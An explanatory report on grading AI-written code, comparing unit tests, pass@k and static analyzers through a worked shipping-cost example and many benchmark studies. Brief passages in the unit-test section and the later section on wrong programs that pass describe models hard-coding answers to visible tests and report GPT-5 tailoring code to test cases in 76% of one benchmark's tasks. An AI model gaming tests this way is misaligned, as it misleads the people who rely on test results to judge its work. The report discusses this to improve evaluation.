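# Grading AI-generated code with static analysis as well as unit tests

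## What unit tests and static analyzers each measure

Anyone who trains, buys or uses a large language model that writes software needs a way to grade its code. The standard method is unit testing, which runs each program on a few inputs and checks the answers. Static analysis uses a tool to search the source text, without running the program, for patterns that tend to cause trouble. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found researchers using both methods, along with studies of human developers. The two methods measure different things, so a program can do well on one and badly on the other, although people often call both results "code quality".

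### Two programs for the same job

An online shop wants a function that works out the shipping cost of a parcel from its weight, the destination country and whether the customer is a member. Here is one way to write it in Python, Version A:

```python
RATES = {  # country: (base fee, fee per kilogram), in euros
    "DE": (4.0, 1.0),
    "AT": (4.0, 1.0),
    "US": (9.0, 3.0),
}
MEMBER_FACTOR = 0.5


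def shipping_cost(weight_kg, country, is_member):
    base, per_kg = RATES[country]
    cost = base + per_kg * weight_kg
    if is_member:
        cost = cost * MEMBER_FACTOR
    return cost
```

The table at the top gives each country a base fee and a fee per kilogram. The function looks up the right row, does the sum and halves the result for members. Version B does the same arithmetic:

```python
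def shipping_cost(weight_kg, country, is_member, quotes=[]):
    try:
        if country == "DE":
            if is_member:
                cost = (4.0 + 1.0 * weight_kg) * 0.5
            else:
                cost = 4.0 + 1.0 * weight_kg
        elif country == "AT":
            if is_member:
                cost = (4.0 + 1.0 * weight_kg) * 0.5
            else:
                cost = 4.0 + 1.0 * weight_kg
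        elif country == "US":
            if is_member:
                cost = (9.0 + 3.0 * weight_kg) * 0.5
            else:
                cost = 9.0 + 3.0 * weight_kg
        quotes.append(cost)
        return cost
    except:
        return 0.0
```

Version B spells out a formula for every combination of country and membership in nested conditions, and the Austrian branch copies the German one line for line. Two further faults are easier to miss. Python creates the list in `quotes=[]`, a mutable default argument, once when it defines the function and reuses it for every call, so prices from all customers accumulate in it for as long as the program runs. The bare `except:` at the bottom catches any error and returns a price of zero. For a parcel to France, no branch sets `cost`, so the next line fails, the `except:` catches the error, and the shop charges nothing for shipping. Version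 A stops with an error in the same situation, which a developer would at least notice.

### Unit tests and pass@k

A unit test calls one small part of a program with chosen inputs and compares the result with the answer its author expected. The Python documentation's *unittest* page defines a test case as a check for "a specific response to a particular set of inputs". Four of them for the shipping function could look like this, as assertions (statements that stop the program when they are false):

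```python
assert shipping_cost(2, "DE", False) == 6.0
assert shipping_cost(2, "DE", True) == 3.0
assert shipping_cost(2, "AT", False) == 6.0
assert shipping_cost(2, "US", False) == 15.0
```

Both versions pass all four unit tests. None of the tests covers an American member, a French address or a weight entered as text, so A and B get the same grade if only unit tests count.

Public tests are available to the model, or to the software that selects and revises its code, while hidden tests are withheld until grading. If all four assertions are public, a model could write a function that returns 6.0, 3.0, 6.0 and 15.0 for those exact calls without computing anything. Hidden tests are the usual defence against this.

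A coding benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a description for the model and tests for the grader. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set the pattern with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model gets a function's name, arguments and a short description, often with a worked example or two, and writes the body. The grading software runs the result in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the network and the rest of the machine, because nobody knows beforehand what the code will do. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test, with no partial credit.

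Earlier benchmarks had mostly compared the model's text with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that these similarity scores overlapped heavily for correct and incorrect programs. A and B illustrate why, since they return the same prices but share almost no lines.

Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same prompt yields a different program each time. Hence pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests for a task. One could draw k programs and look whether any of them passes, but the estimate would jump about a lot. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n (200 in their case), count the c programs that pass, and compute

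`pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain only failures, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one success. If fewer than k programs failed, no all-failing group exists and the result is 1.

Suppose a model writes ten shipping functions and three of them pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. For k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five functions, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which gives 0.83, is biased. The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

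The meaning of the score depends heavily on k. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure applies only to a user who can tell which of the hundred programs works. For someone who takes the first answer, the relevant score is pass@1. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a training method for code-writing models, still uses pass@1 on hidden tests as its main measure.

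For larger tasks, in which the model has to change an existing software project, the usual score is the resolve rate, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code. The resolve rate is the share of tasks in which the model's change makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that passed before. All these scores depend on the quality of the tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, and almost every result dropped.

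### Static analysis

A static analyzer examines source code without running it. Engineers at Google give two examples of what such tools catch: a test that never runs, and a badly formed logging statement that would crash the program when executed.

A test follows one path through a program. According to IEEE's *Static Analysis* overview, static analysis reasons about all possible executions, so it can catch faults that appear only with inputs nobody thought to try. Tools vary in how fully they do this. The simplest, linters, match suspicious patterns in the code, while more complex tools use mathematical theories of program behavior.

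A finding is a report that the code breaks a rule at a particular place. Some findings are code smells, patterns that work but suggest the code will be hard to understand or change, like B's copied branch. Others come from a bug finder, an analyzer that looks for code likely to fail or be exploitable when it runs. A bug finder might report B's shared list and its bare `except:`. The line between the two kinds is partly convention. SonarSource, which makes the analyzer SonarQube, sorts findings into bugs, vulnerabilities and code smells, and another vendor might well classify the same pattern differently.

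Analyzers can also produce numerical scores. A complexity score typically rises as a function gains branches, and a maintainability score summarizes in one number how easy the code is to understand and change. Scores are convenient for ranking programs, but they don't identify particular lines, so a developer who disagrees with a score has little specific to dispute.

Static analyzers have no information about what the task requires. Changing Germany's base fee in Version A from 4.0 to 40.0 makes the first assertion fail but leaves the linter's output unchanged.

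### The quality characteristics

Software engineers had a vocabulary for these differences well before language models wrote code. In the standard ISO/IEC 25010, ISO/IEC (2023), the international standards bodies, divide the quality of a product into nine characteristics. Four of them matter most here:

- **Functional suitability**: the product provides functions that meet its users' stated and implied needs.
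- **Maintainability**: the people who look after the product can modify it effectively and efficiently.
- **Reliability**: the product performs its functions for a specified period without interruptions and failures.
- **Security**: the product protects information and data, and withstands attack.

The other five are performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, flexibility and safety. Unit tests measure functional correctness, which is only one part of functional suitability, itself one of the nine characteristics. Functional suitability also covers whether the product does all the specified tasks and whether its functions help people get those tasks done.

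A January 2026 draft of the companion standard on measurement (ISO/IEC, 2026) separates *behavioural* measures, which need running software, from *inherent* ones, which need only the source code or a design document. Failures during testing are behavioural. Complexity and conformity to coding rules are inherent, and the draft includes measures for both under maintainability. It also recommends inherent measures that are strongly related to the behaviour they should predict. By that criterion, a count of static analysis findings belongs in a grade only if it correlates with failures or with difficulty in changing the code.

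Another standard, ISO/IEC 5055, relies on static analysis alone. Curtis, Martin and Douziech (2022) describe its method in *Measuring the Structural Quality of Software Systems*. The standard lists 138 severe weaknesses, assigns them to maintainability, reliability, security and performance efficiency, and counts how many of each an analyzer detects. It does not cover functional suitability. To explain why such a standard is needed, Curtis and colleagues quote the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis: "We cannot write a test case to verify a system's reliability." That is a little strong, since a fifth assertion with a French address would expose B's free shipping, but someone would have to think of testing that case first.

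Two of B's faults appear in the list of weaknesses in ISO/IEC (2021), copy-pasted code under maintainability and detecting an error without acting on it under reliability. The mutable default argument is peculiar to Python and has no obvious entry, but it seems to belong under reliability because it allows one call to affect the next. The categories overlap, and fifty of the 138 weaknesses count towards two characteristics.

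Maintainability is the hardest of the four to measure, because it concerns changes that nobody has requested yet. arc42, a reference site on software quality, quotes Kazman and colleagues, who define it as the amount of work it takes to modify, test and maintain the software, an amount that may depend on who does the work. A static analyzer doesn't observe that work, but a change request makes it visible. Suppose the shop decides that members will now pay three quarters of the normal price instead of half.

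In Version A the developer only has to set `MEMBER_FACTOR = 0.75`, but in Version B the factor 0.5 appears in three separate formulas. The only assertion involving a member has Germany as the destination, so the developer updates that assertion to expect 4.5, edits the German formula and runs the tests. All four pass, even though Austrian and American members still pay half.

### Three jobs for a grade

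People use grades for code in three ways, and a measure that is good enough for one may be quite unfit for another.

False alarms matter least when comparing models, because the grade is an average over many programs, unless they affect one model's style more often than another's. A model that writes twice as much code has twice as many places for a finding to turn up, so Curtis and colleagues suggest dividing counts by the size of the software for benchmarking. Demand for such comparisons has grown as test scores have neared their maximum. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of tasks in existing software projects, Kadam reports the leading system at 97.00% in September 2026 and the third at 96.20%, a gap too small to help much in choosing between them.

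Accepting or rejecting a single change is harder, because errors can't average out. A false alarm delays good work, and a missed flaw goes into the product. Companies already automate part of this decision. SonarSource's *SonarQube Server* checks each proposed change against its rules, and a "quality gate" shows the team whether the project is ready for production. Curtis and colleagues note that customers can also write limits into contracts and mark the most dangerous weaknesses as unacceptable. In these settings, at least, a person can read a finding and overrule it.

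The third job of a grade is to help produce better code. Software can generate several candidate programs and keep the one that scores best, return the findings to the model for revision, or reward the model during training for a good score. Chen and colleagues tried an early version of the first approach, using test results. With one sample per problem, a further-trained Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval. With a hundred samples per problem, keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability raised that to 44.5%, and keeping one that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%. The last figure comes from choosing and grading with the same tests, so it is a ceiling that nobody without those tests should expect to reach.

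Analyzer scores have the same problem. Kadam finds it throughout the literature, where most quality numbers come from the kind of tool that some techniques also use as feedback. He proposes holding back at least one instrument for each kind of quality, so that it plays no part in selecting, revising or training the code. This independent measure does for quality what hidden tests do for correctness. In Version B, for example, changing `except:` to `except Exception:` is enough to satisfy a rule against bare excepts, even though the parcel to France still ships for free.

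## What passing the tests leaves unseen

Version B of the shipping function passes all four of its unit tests but is still a bad program, for two unrelated reasons. It charges nothing for shipping to France, an error that none of the tests cover. It also calculates the member discount in three different formulas, which give correct prices now but would all have to be updated if the discount changed.

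When a program passes every test but is still poor, the way to improve the grading depends on the flaw. Better tests can catch a mistake in free shipping, but finding repeated formulas takes a different tool, such as static analysis.

### Wrong programs that pass

In 2023 it was easy to show that tests were too weak. EvalPlus extended HumanEval's tests 80-fold, largely by altering existing inputs automatically and comparing each program's answer with a reference solution's. The largest drops in pass@k were between 19 and 29 percent, caused by programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

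Those numbers are out of date. Kadam has since run current models on the extended tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 96.40% of the tasks on the first attempt. Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, solved 96.06%. He thinks this benchmark was probably in the models' training data, so memorization may account for some of their scores. On contest problems published after July 1, 2026, which no model had seen, the closed models in his comparison solved only 67% to 70%, though contest problems are also harder.

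If all the cases in a test suite come from the reference solution, they check that a program does everything the reference does, but they may not include the inputs on which the program does something extra. In *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025) therefore used EvoSuite, a tool that writes unit tests automatically, to generate tests from both the reference solution and the model's program, then ran both programs on the combined set. Tests generated from Version B could well include a country missing from the price list, with zero as the expected price. Version A would stop with an error on that test, exposing the fault. Under this stricter check, the best of their four models (all from 2021 to 2023) passed on 74.3% of 1,000 Java tasks and the worst on 47.0%.

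Extra tests also need to stay hidden from the model. Kadam cites a benchmark built to detect code tailored to particular test cases, and GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the benchmark's tasks.

### Working programs that an attacker can break

Security can be tested, but functional test suites normally don't test it. For example, a suite may check that a customer can log in with the right password, but it rarely checks what happens when somebody types a database command into the password field.

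BaxBench, as Kadam describes it, has models write back ends, the server-side part of a web application, for 392 tasks. The grader runs functional tests on each program and then attacks it with real exploits. In the original study, the exploits succeeded on around half of each model's functionally correct programs. A successful exploit is stronger evidence than an analyzer's warning because it shows that an attack works.

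Kadam reran BaxBench on 2026 models. Closed models produced a program that was both correct and secure on 56% to 59% of tasks, leading open-weight models on 40% to 52%, and smaller open models on 26% to 33%. The remaining programs are not all exploitable, because some failed their functional tests. But newer models have not eliminated insecure code.

The gap is easier to see on SusVibes, a benchmark for agents, which are models that edit a real code repository over many steps. For every leading model in Kadam's comparison, the share of tasks that passed the functional tests was 38 to 44 percentage points higher than the share that passed the security tests. In the study that introduced SusVibes, most of the working solutions were insecure even when the request contained hints about the vulnerability.

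By comparison, the same models lost only 1 to 8 points for poor quality on FrontierCode, a benchmark that Kadam uses for maintainability. I would not conclude from this that agents' code is easy to maintain, and the report's argument does not depend on that conclusion. An exploit either works or doesn't, but the penalty for poor quality depends on how strict each benchmark's criteria are.

A program that fails its functional tests may pass the security tests only because it lacks the part that an attack would target. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) therefore gives no credit to programs that pass the security tests but not the functional ones.

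The choice of tasks matters just as much. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran three static analyzers on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. For ten representative models, the average number of security findings per program rounds to 0.00 at every level of difficulty. Contest programs read input and print results, so they have little to attack, and a clean security report on them is little evidence that a model writes secure code.

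### Findings in code that works

Nothing demonstrates poor readability the way an exploit demonstrates a security flaw, and most of the evidence on qualities like readability comes from static analyzers. Huang and colleagues provide some of the cleanest evidence because they report separately on programs that passed their tests. Among programs that solved hard contest problems, the ten models' averages ranged from 0.85 to 2.77 SonarQube maintainability findings per program.

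Models that write working code can also differ greatly in how they write it. On the same hard problems, the passing programs of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B drew about 945 warnings per thousand lines from Pylint, a Python linter, while none of the other nine models exceeded 72. Almost one warning per line suggests a single pattern repeated throughout the code, which the tests could not detect.

In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave five models 4,442 Java tasks and ran SonarQube on the results with its default set of about 550 rules. All three work for SonarQube's vendor, which benefits commercially from their conclusion that static analysis is a valuable safeguard, but the counts are still informative. For every model, 90% to 93% of the findings were code smells, 5% to 8% were bugs and about 2% were security vulnerabilities. Unused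 or redundant code made up 15% of the smells from Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% of those from OpenCoder-8B, the smallest model.

There were few vulnerabilities, but SonarQube rated between 56% and 71% of them "blocker", its highest severity. The vulnerabilities included passwords written directly into the code.

These findings come from all the programs in the study, including those that failed their tests, and only two of the three sets of tasks had tests. The abstract, however, describes them as findings in solutions that passed. The study therefore shows what these models' Java looks like in general, and is weaker evidence about passing code than the abstract suggests.

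Paul and colleagues also compared their models' programs with human reference solutions, taken from textbooks and highly rated answers on the programming site Stack Overflow. Using three analyzers, they counted an average of 19.4 findings per reference solution and between 27.6 and 35.8 per model-written program, depending on the model. The average across the four models was 63% higher than for the reference solutions.

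The breakdown by type makes the increase much less alarming. Nearly four fifths of the extra findings concern indentation, which a formatting tool can quickly correct. Without the category for alignment and placement, the increase falls from 63% to about 31%. Another rule, for classes that nothing uses, fired about once per model-written program and never on a reference solution. That looks more like a difference in how the code was packaged than a thousand separate design mistakes, and also excluding that rule brings the increase down to about 19%. The rest of the increase is mostly missing comments, overlong lines and unexplained numbers in the code. The models did slightly better than people on unused imports.

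Kadam's review, however, includes *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025), which found fewer bugs in the models' code than in human code. This is compatible with Paul and colleagues' result, since a program can have more smells but fewer bugs.

### Do stronger models write cleaner code?

Code can pass its tests and still have many findings, so test scores may be unrelated to quality. Sabra and colleagues come close to this view, reporting "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of findings in its code. Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026) go further in *Benchmarking the Titans*, calling correctness and quality "empirically orthogonal". They found a correlation of r = 0.075 between the two across 340 C# programs, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

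Kadam found almost the opposite. Across thirteen current models, the pass rate on new contest problems correlates with finding density at r = −0.96, so the models that solve more problems write code with fewer maintainability findings per thousand lines. But *AI-Generated Smells* (2026) reports that more capable models write more bloated and more tightly coupled code, in which a change to one part forces changes to others.

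Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies count. Sabra and colleagues' data show this well because several measures can be calculated from the same programs. The columns for lines and findings per task, and the correlations in the last row, were calculated for this report from the study's totals.

| Model | Tests passed | Lines per task | Findings per task | Findings per passing task | Finding density |
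|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.04% | 83 | 1.63 | 2.11 | 19.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.46% | 65 | 1.48 | 2.04 | 22.82 |
| GPT-4o | 69.67% | 47 | 1.23 | 1.77 | 26.08 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.47% | 44 | 1.16 | 1.89 | 26.20 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.43% | 27 | 0.88 | 1.45 | 32.45 |
| Correlation with tests passed | | +0.93 | +0.94 | +0.78 | −0.89 |

The better models have more findings per task but fewer relative to the length of their code, and the correlation adjusted for length is not far from Kadam's. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote three times as much code as OpenCoder-8B for the same tasks but had less than twice as many findings. "No direct correlation" is an odd description of the table, although five models are too few to put much weight on any of these correlations.

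The column for findings per passing task also has a misleading name. Its figures match the total number of findings, including those in failed programs, divided by the number of tasks the model would have passed if its pass rate held for all 4,442. A model that fails more often therefore gets a higher figure even if its code has the same number of findings.

Whether to grade on total findings or findings per line depends on what the grade is for. The total matters to a developer maintaining the program, who must deal with every finding and read every line. Findings per line is a fairer measure for comparing the quality of two models' code, but a model could lower it by padding its code with harmless lines. *AI-Generated Smells* reports that code volume predicts structural decline almost perfectly, as one would expect of any measure that grows with length.

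### Models, programs and tasks

Kadam's correlation is calculated across thirteen models, with one data point for each, while Ghalandarian and colleagues' is calculated across 340 programs. A correlation across models can differ greatly from one across programs even when both are correct.

Suppose three hypothetical models pass 90%, 70% and 50% of their tasks and average 20, 25 and 30 findings per thousand lines, respectively. Across the models, the correlation between pass rate and average finding density is exactly −1. Suppose also that, within each model, finding density is distributed the same way in passing and failing programs, with a standard deviation of 15 around the model's average. When all the programs are pooled, the correlation between passing and finding density is only about −0.09. In this example, a model's pass rate predicts its average finding density exactly, but whether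 a single program passed is almost no help in predicting that program's density.

Real programs behave roughly like this. Paul and colleagues split each model's output into correct and incorrect programs. For ChatGPT and Codex, the two groups' findings differed too little to distinguish from chance. Gemini Pro's incorrect programs had 11% more findings than its correct ones, while incorrect programs from Falcon, the weakest model, had 26% fewer.

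Another problem with the C# result is that only 16 of the 340 programs failed any test. Ghalandarian and colleagues used 85 easy tasks adapted from HumanEval. With so few failures, the correlation would be only about 0.2 even if the failing programs had scored a full standard deviation lower on quality, which is a large gap. Kadam's models, by contrast, solve between 22% and 70% of the contest problems, so their pass rates vary enough for a correlation with quality to show.

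The paper's quality score averages five components, one of which is correctness, so it cannot be independent of the test results. The paper describes the fifth component as running speed in one place and as "professionalism" (documentation comments and checks for missing values) in another. It acknowledges the overlap with correctness and leaves a score that excludes correctness for future work. Until someone calculates that score, the correlation of r = 0.075 is poor evidence that code quality and correctness are unrelated.

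Static analysis results also vary with the task. When the four models solved the same C# tasks, the complexity of their programs correlated at 0.63 to 0.69 for every pair of models, so a good part of the complexity came from the task rather than the model. Harder tasks need longer programs, and longer programs have more findings. In Huang and colleagues' data, passing programs by Qwen3-235B-A22B had an average of 5.19 Pylint findings on easy problems and 13.87 on hard ones. These totals alone would suggest that the model's code got sloppier as the problems got harder, but the density of findings fell from 457 to 338 per thousand lines.

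The relationship between pass rates and code quality can depend on the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, Huang and colleagues found that models with higher pass rates tended to write longer and more complex code. When they repeated the analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the models, higher pass rates more often went with fewer static analysis findings and better maintainability scores. HumanEval asks for short functions, which leave a strong model little room to add length or complexity. Neither benchmark tests agents that repeatedly extend their own code, which tends to get worse as they do so.

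### Should failed programs count?

It seems clear that a study of what tests miss should include only programs that pass them. An unfinished program may be short and free of findings because the difficult part is missing, and it shouldn't be rewarded for that. Kadam counts findings on all programs, correct or not, and concedes that a technique could therefore appear to improve maintainability by breaking code.

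But dropping the failures changes which tasks each model is graded on. A weak model passes mainly the easier problems, so its remaining programs may look cleaner for that reason alone. In Huang and colleagues' results for hard problems, the average length of Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs falls from 46 lines to 39 when only passing programs count, as one would expect if it failed on the problems that needed the most code. But Mistral-Large's average rises from 26 lines to 32, which is consistent with many of its failed programs being short and unfinished.

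The fairest method would be to compare programs task by task, using only tasks that every model solved. This would remove unfinished programs and differences in task difficulty, but it would also exclude the hardest tasks, where quality may matter most. None of the correlations above comes from such a comparison.

Kadam's result seems the most relevant to current models because it covers the widest range of ability and doesn't rest on finding density alone. The pass rate also correlates at 0.90 with the ratings of an LLM judge, a language model that scored the code, and at 0.97 with the share of BaxBench programs that are both correct and secure. It correlates only weakly with Kadam's two efficiency measures, at 0.22 and 0.15, so stronger models do not write noticeably faster code.

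The correlation of −0.96 measures how consistently the models follow the trend, not how much they differ. Among the four models that Kadam studied in most depth, the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, still had 21.37 maintainability findings per thousand lines, about a quarter fewer than the weakest model's 29.22.

For a buyer choosing between a model that solves 25% of new problems and one that solves 70%, the test score is therefore also a decent guide to quality. It is much less useful when two models have similar scores. In Sabra and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 had a pass rate almost five points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and a lower density of static-analysis findings, yet it produced 58 blocker bugs, which can stop an application from working, compared with 25 for the older model. The newer model wrote more code, but not nearly enough to explain the increase.

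## Choosing smell detectors and bug finders

The count of 58 blocker bugs for Claude Sonnet 4 came from SonarQube with its default rules. Another analyzer would have given a different count, perhaps a very different one, because analyzers check for different things. On Version B of the shipping function, for example, Pylint reports the shared list and the bare `except:`, while Bandit, which checks Python code for security flaws, reports nothing. Anyone who grades code with these tools has to know which problems each one checks for and how many of those it misses.

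### How an analyzer produces a finding

Almost every analyzer begins by parsing the code into a syntax tree, in which each node is one construct of the language. Much shortened, the tree for Version B looks like this:

```
FunctionDef shipping_cost
    arguments
        weight_kg, country, is_member
        quotes, default: List (empty)
    Try
        If country == "DE" ...
        Call quotes.append(cost)
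        Return cost
        ExceptHandler, type: none
            Return 0.0
```

Most rules need a syntax tree, and code with a syntax error can't be parsed into one. A program that doesn't parse can therefore have fewer findings than one that works.

A pattern rule describes a shape in the tree and fires (produces a finding) wherever that shape occurs. Pylint's `dangerous-default-value` fires on Version B because the default for `quotes` is a list, and `bare-except` fires because the exception handler doesn't specify an exception type. Ruff, a faster Python linter that reimplements rules from many older tools, has equivalents of both. A pattern rule can also compare two parts of the tree. SonarQube's rule against branches with identical bodies fires on the copied Austrian branch. Pylint's check for duplicate code compares separate files, so it misses a copy within one function.

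Bandit works the same way, running security rules over the syntax tree of a Python program (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*). One of its rules covers handlers that catch an error and do nothing (`except: pass`). Version B's handler returns zero instead, which is worse for the shop but doesn't match the rule.

A type checker works out what kind of value each expression holds and looks for combinations that cannot work. MyPy, a type checker for Python, relies on annotations in the code. By default, it has long skipped the bodies of functions without annotations, so it checks nothing inside Version B as written. If the developer annotates the weight as a number, Version B still passes because its arithmetic is consistent, but a call elsewhere in the shop's code that passes the weight as text now produces a finding. This finding is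 useful because multiplying a fee by text raises an error, which the bare `except:` catches, and the parcel then ships for free.

Data-flow analysis follows values along the paths a program could take. If the country is not one of the three in the list, `quotes.append(cost)` uses `cost` before anything has assigned it. Pylint reports this as `possibly-used-before-assignment`, and MyPy has an optional check for the same fault. These checks come closest to detecting the problem with the French parcel, but they report only that `cost` may have no value. No rule connects that finding with the handler that turns the resulting error into a price of zero.

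Taint tracking is data-flow analysis for security. Its rules list sources, where outside data enters the program, and sinks, such as database commands, where that data could do harm. The analyzer looks for a path from a source to a sink along which nothing makes the data safe. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes how CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, turns the code into a database that includes data-flow graphs and then queries it to find such paths. Version B has no dangerous sink, so taint tracking correctly finds nothing.

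*Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) has an example that shows how taint tracking differs from pattern matching. GPT-4o wrote a function that counts the rows of a database table, with the line `query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"`. Bandit reported a possible SQL injection because the code builds the query by pasting text together. A taint tracker would normally report nothing, because it needs to see where `table_name` comes from and the function has no callers. Either result could be right. If the name always comes from the developer's own code, an attacker can't exploit the query, but if it comes from a web form, the vulnerability is serious.

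No single syntax-tree node identifies a design smell like Long Method, so tools count something and compare the count with a limit. Pylint's `too-many-branches` allows twelve branches per function by default. Version B has ten: three for the countries, six for membership and one for the exception handler. Adding France in the same style would fix the free-shipping bug but raise the count to 13, so Pylint would start flagging the program even though it had become more correct.

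None of these rules fires on the discount factor's appearance in three formulas, although that was what made the change request go wrong.

### Nine tools compared

The table covers the tools that come up most often in studies of generated code, along with Ruff and MyPy.

| Tool | What it looks for | Needs a build? | How it labels findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pylint | Style, smells and likely errors in Python | No, but imported packages should be installed | Convention, refactor, warning or error |
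| Ruff | Patterns in Python, mostly within one file | No | Rule code |
| MyPy | Type errors in Python | No, but needs annotations | Error, with a code |
| Bandit | Insecure patterns in Python | No | Severity and confidence, each from low to high |
| PMD | Style, design and error patterns in Java and other languages | No | Priority from 1 to 5 |
| SpotBugs | Bug patterns in compiled Java | Yes | Rank from 1 to 20, plus confidence |
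| SonarQube | Bugs, vulnerabilities and smells in many languages | For Java, yes | Severity from info to blocker |
| Infer | Null values, leaks and similar faults in Java and C-family languages | Yes | Error, warning or advice |
| CodeQL | Mainly security flaws, through data flow, in many languages | Not for Python; optional for Java in recent versions | Error, warning or recommendation, plus a score for security |

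The build column matters more for generated code than for ordinary projects. A model often writes a single class that refers to others that don't exist, and SpotBugs and Infer cannot analyze it until the missing classes are supplied. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) reports the same problem even with human-written code, because SpotBugs needs every version of a project to compile. Grading software should record a program that doesn't compile as not analyzed, rather than as having no findings.

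The severity labels are not comparable across tools, and Pylint's labels are categories rather than severities. Pylint puts the shared list and the bare `except:` in the same "warning" category as an unused variable. A grading scheme that separates dangerous findings from trivial ones needs another source for that ranking.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how accurate an analyzer is. Precision is the share of its findings that are real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that it finds:

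`precision = true findings / all findings`

`recall = true findings / all real faults`

Suppose that 40 of 100 programs are insecure, and an analyzer flags 20, of which 15 are insecure. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 37.5%. Precision is meaningful only relative to the base rate, which is 40% here. Flagging 20 programs at random would give a precision of about 40%, so an analyzer with that precision would be no more useful to a grader than random flagging.

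Recall is the harder of the two to measure, because it requires knowing which faults the analyzer missed. For Java, researchers have used collections of old bugs that developers later fixed. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Habib and Pradel ran three detectors (SpotBugs, Infer and Google's Error Prone) on 594 such bugs. Together the tools found about 27 and missed the other 95.5%. They mostly found different bugs, so any one alone would have found fewer.

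A larger study got similar results. In *A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran six tools on 1,425 bugs and counted a bug as detected if a warning appeared in the faulty version and disappeared in the fixed one. PMD detected the most bugs, 146 (10.2%), followed by SonarQube with 9.5%. Semgrep, which concentrates on security, detected four.

Even these numbers overstate how many bugs the tools detect. When Liu and colleagues checked whether the warnings matched the actual causes of the bugs, PMD's count fell from 146 to 8, and the best tools, SonarQube and Error Prone, had 12 each. Most of PMD's warnings concerned bad coding practice that happened to disappear when a developer rewrote the faulty lines.

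Of 30 missed bugs that Liu and colleagues examined, 19 required knowledge of a particular subject to detect. For example, one date library could not parse February 29 because it filled in a default year that wasn't a leap year. No general rule would catch that error or a wrong shipping rate for Austria. Another seven bugs appeared only in very unusual circumstances, and four were logic errors.

The developers had already missed these bugs, possibly while running analyzers themselves, so recall on new model-written code could be higher. Better rules could also raise recall, but someone would have to write them first. According to Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023), Mehrpour and LaToza rewrote issues from code reviews as rules and estimated that static analysis might catch up to three quarters of all bugs.

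### How accurate are security analyzers?

CodeQL was built for security, but it still misses most known vulnerabilities. *IRIS* (2024) tested it on 120 hand-validated vulnerabilities in real Java projects, and CodeQL detected 27. Snyk, a commercial tool, found 23, SpotBugs found 4, and Infer found none.

Detection rates varied widely by type of flaw. CodeQL found 22 of the 55 path traversals, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder, but only 4 of 31 cross-site scripting flaws and none of 21 code injections. One cause is that its lists of sources and sinks are incomplete. When *IRIS* replaced them with lists written by GPT-4 and had GPT-4 filter the results, the number of flaws detected rose from 27 to 55.

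On average, about 90% of the paths CodeQL reported did not pass through the known vulnerability. That is an upper bound on its false alarm rate, since some of those paths could lead to real flaws that nobody had recorded. The same measure gave 85% for the GPT-4 version, but a manual check of 50 alarms lowered the estimate to 46%.

The version of CodeQL in that test is now old, but newer work does not suggest the gap has closed. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), methods built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also found most of what the traditional analyzers found.

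All of this concerns human-written code. For generated code, Lunghi and colleagues compared findings from Bandit and Semgrep with independent security checks on three Python benchmarks. SecEvalPlus has security tests, BaxBench uses real exploits, and RiskyPy relies on an LLM judge. The table shows results for the strongest of their three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and includes only programs that worked. The column for programs without findings is calculated from the study's other figures.

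| Benchmark | Insecure, all programs | Insecure, with findings | Insecure, without findings | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 75.0% | 61% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 38.6% | 42% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 47.6% | 27% | 93.8% |

On SecEvalPlus, a clean report barely lowers the chance that a program is insecure, from 62% to 61%. A finding raises it to 75%, but only 12 of the 347 programs had one.

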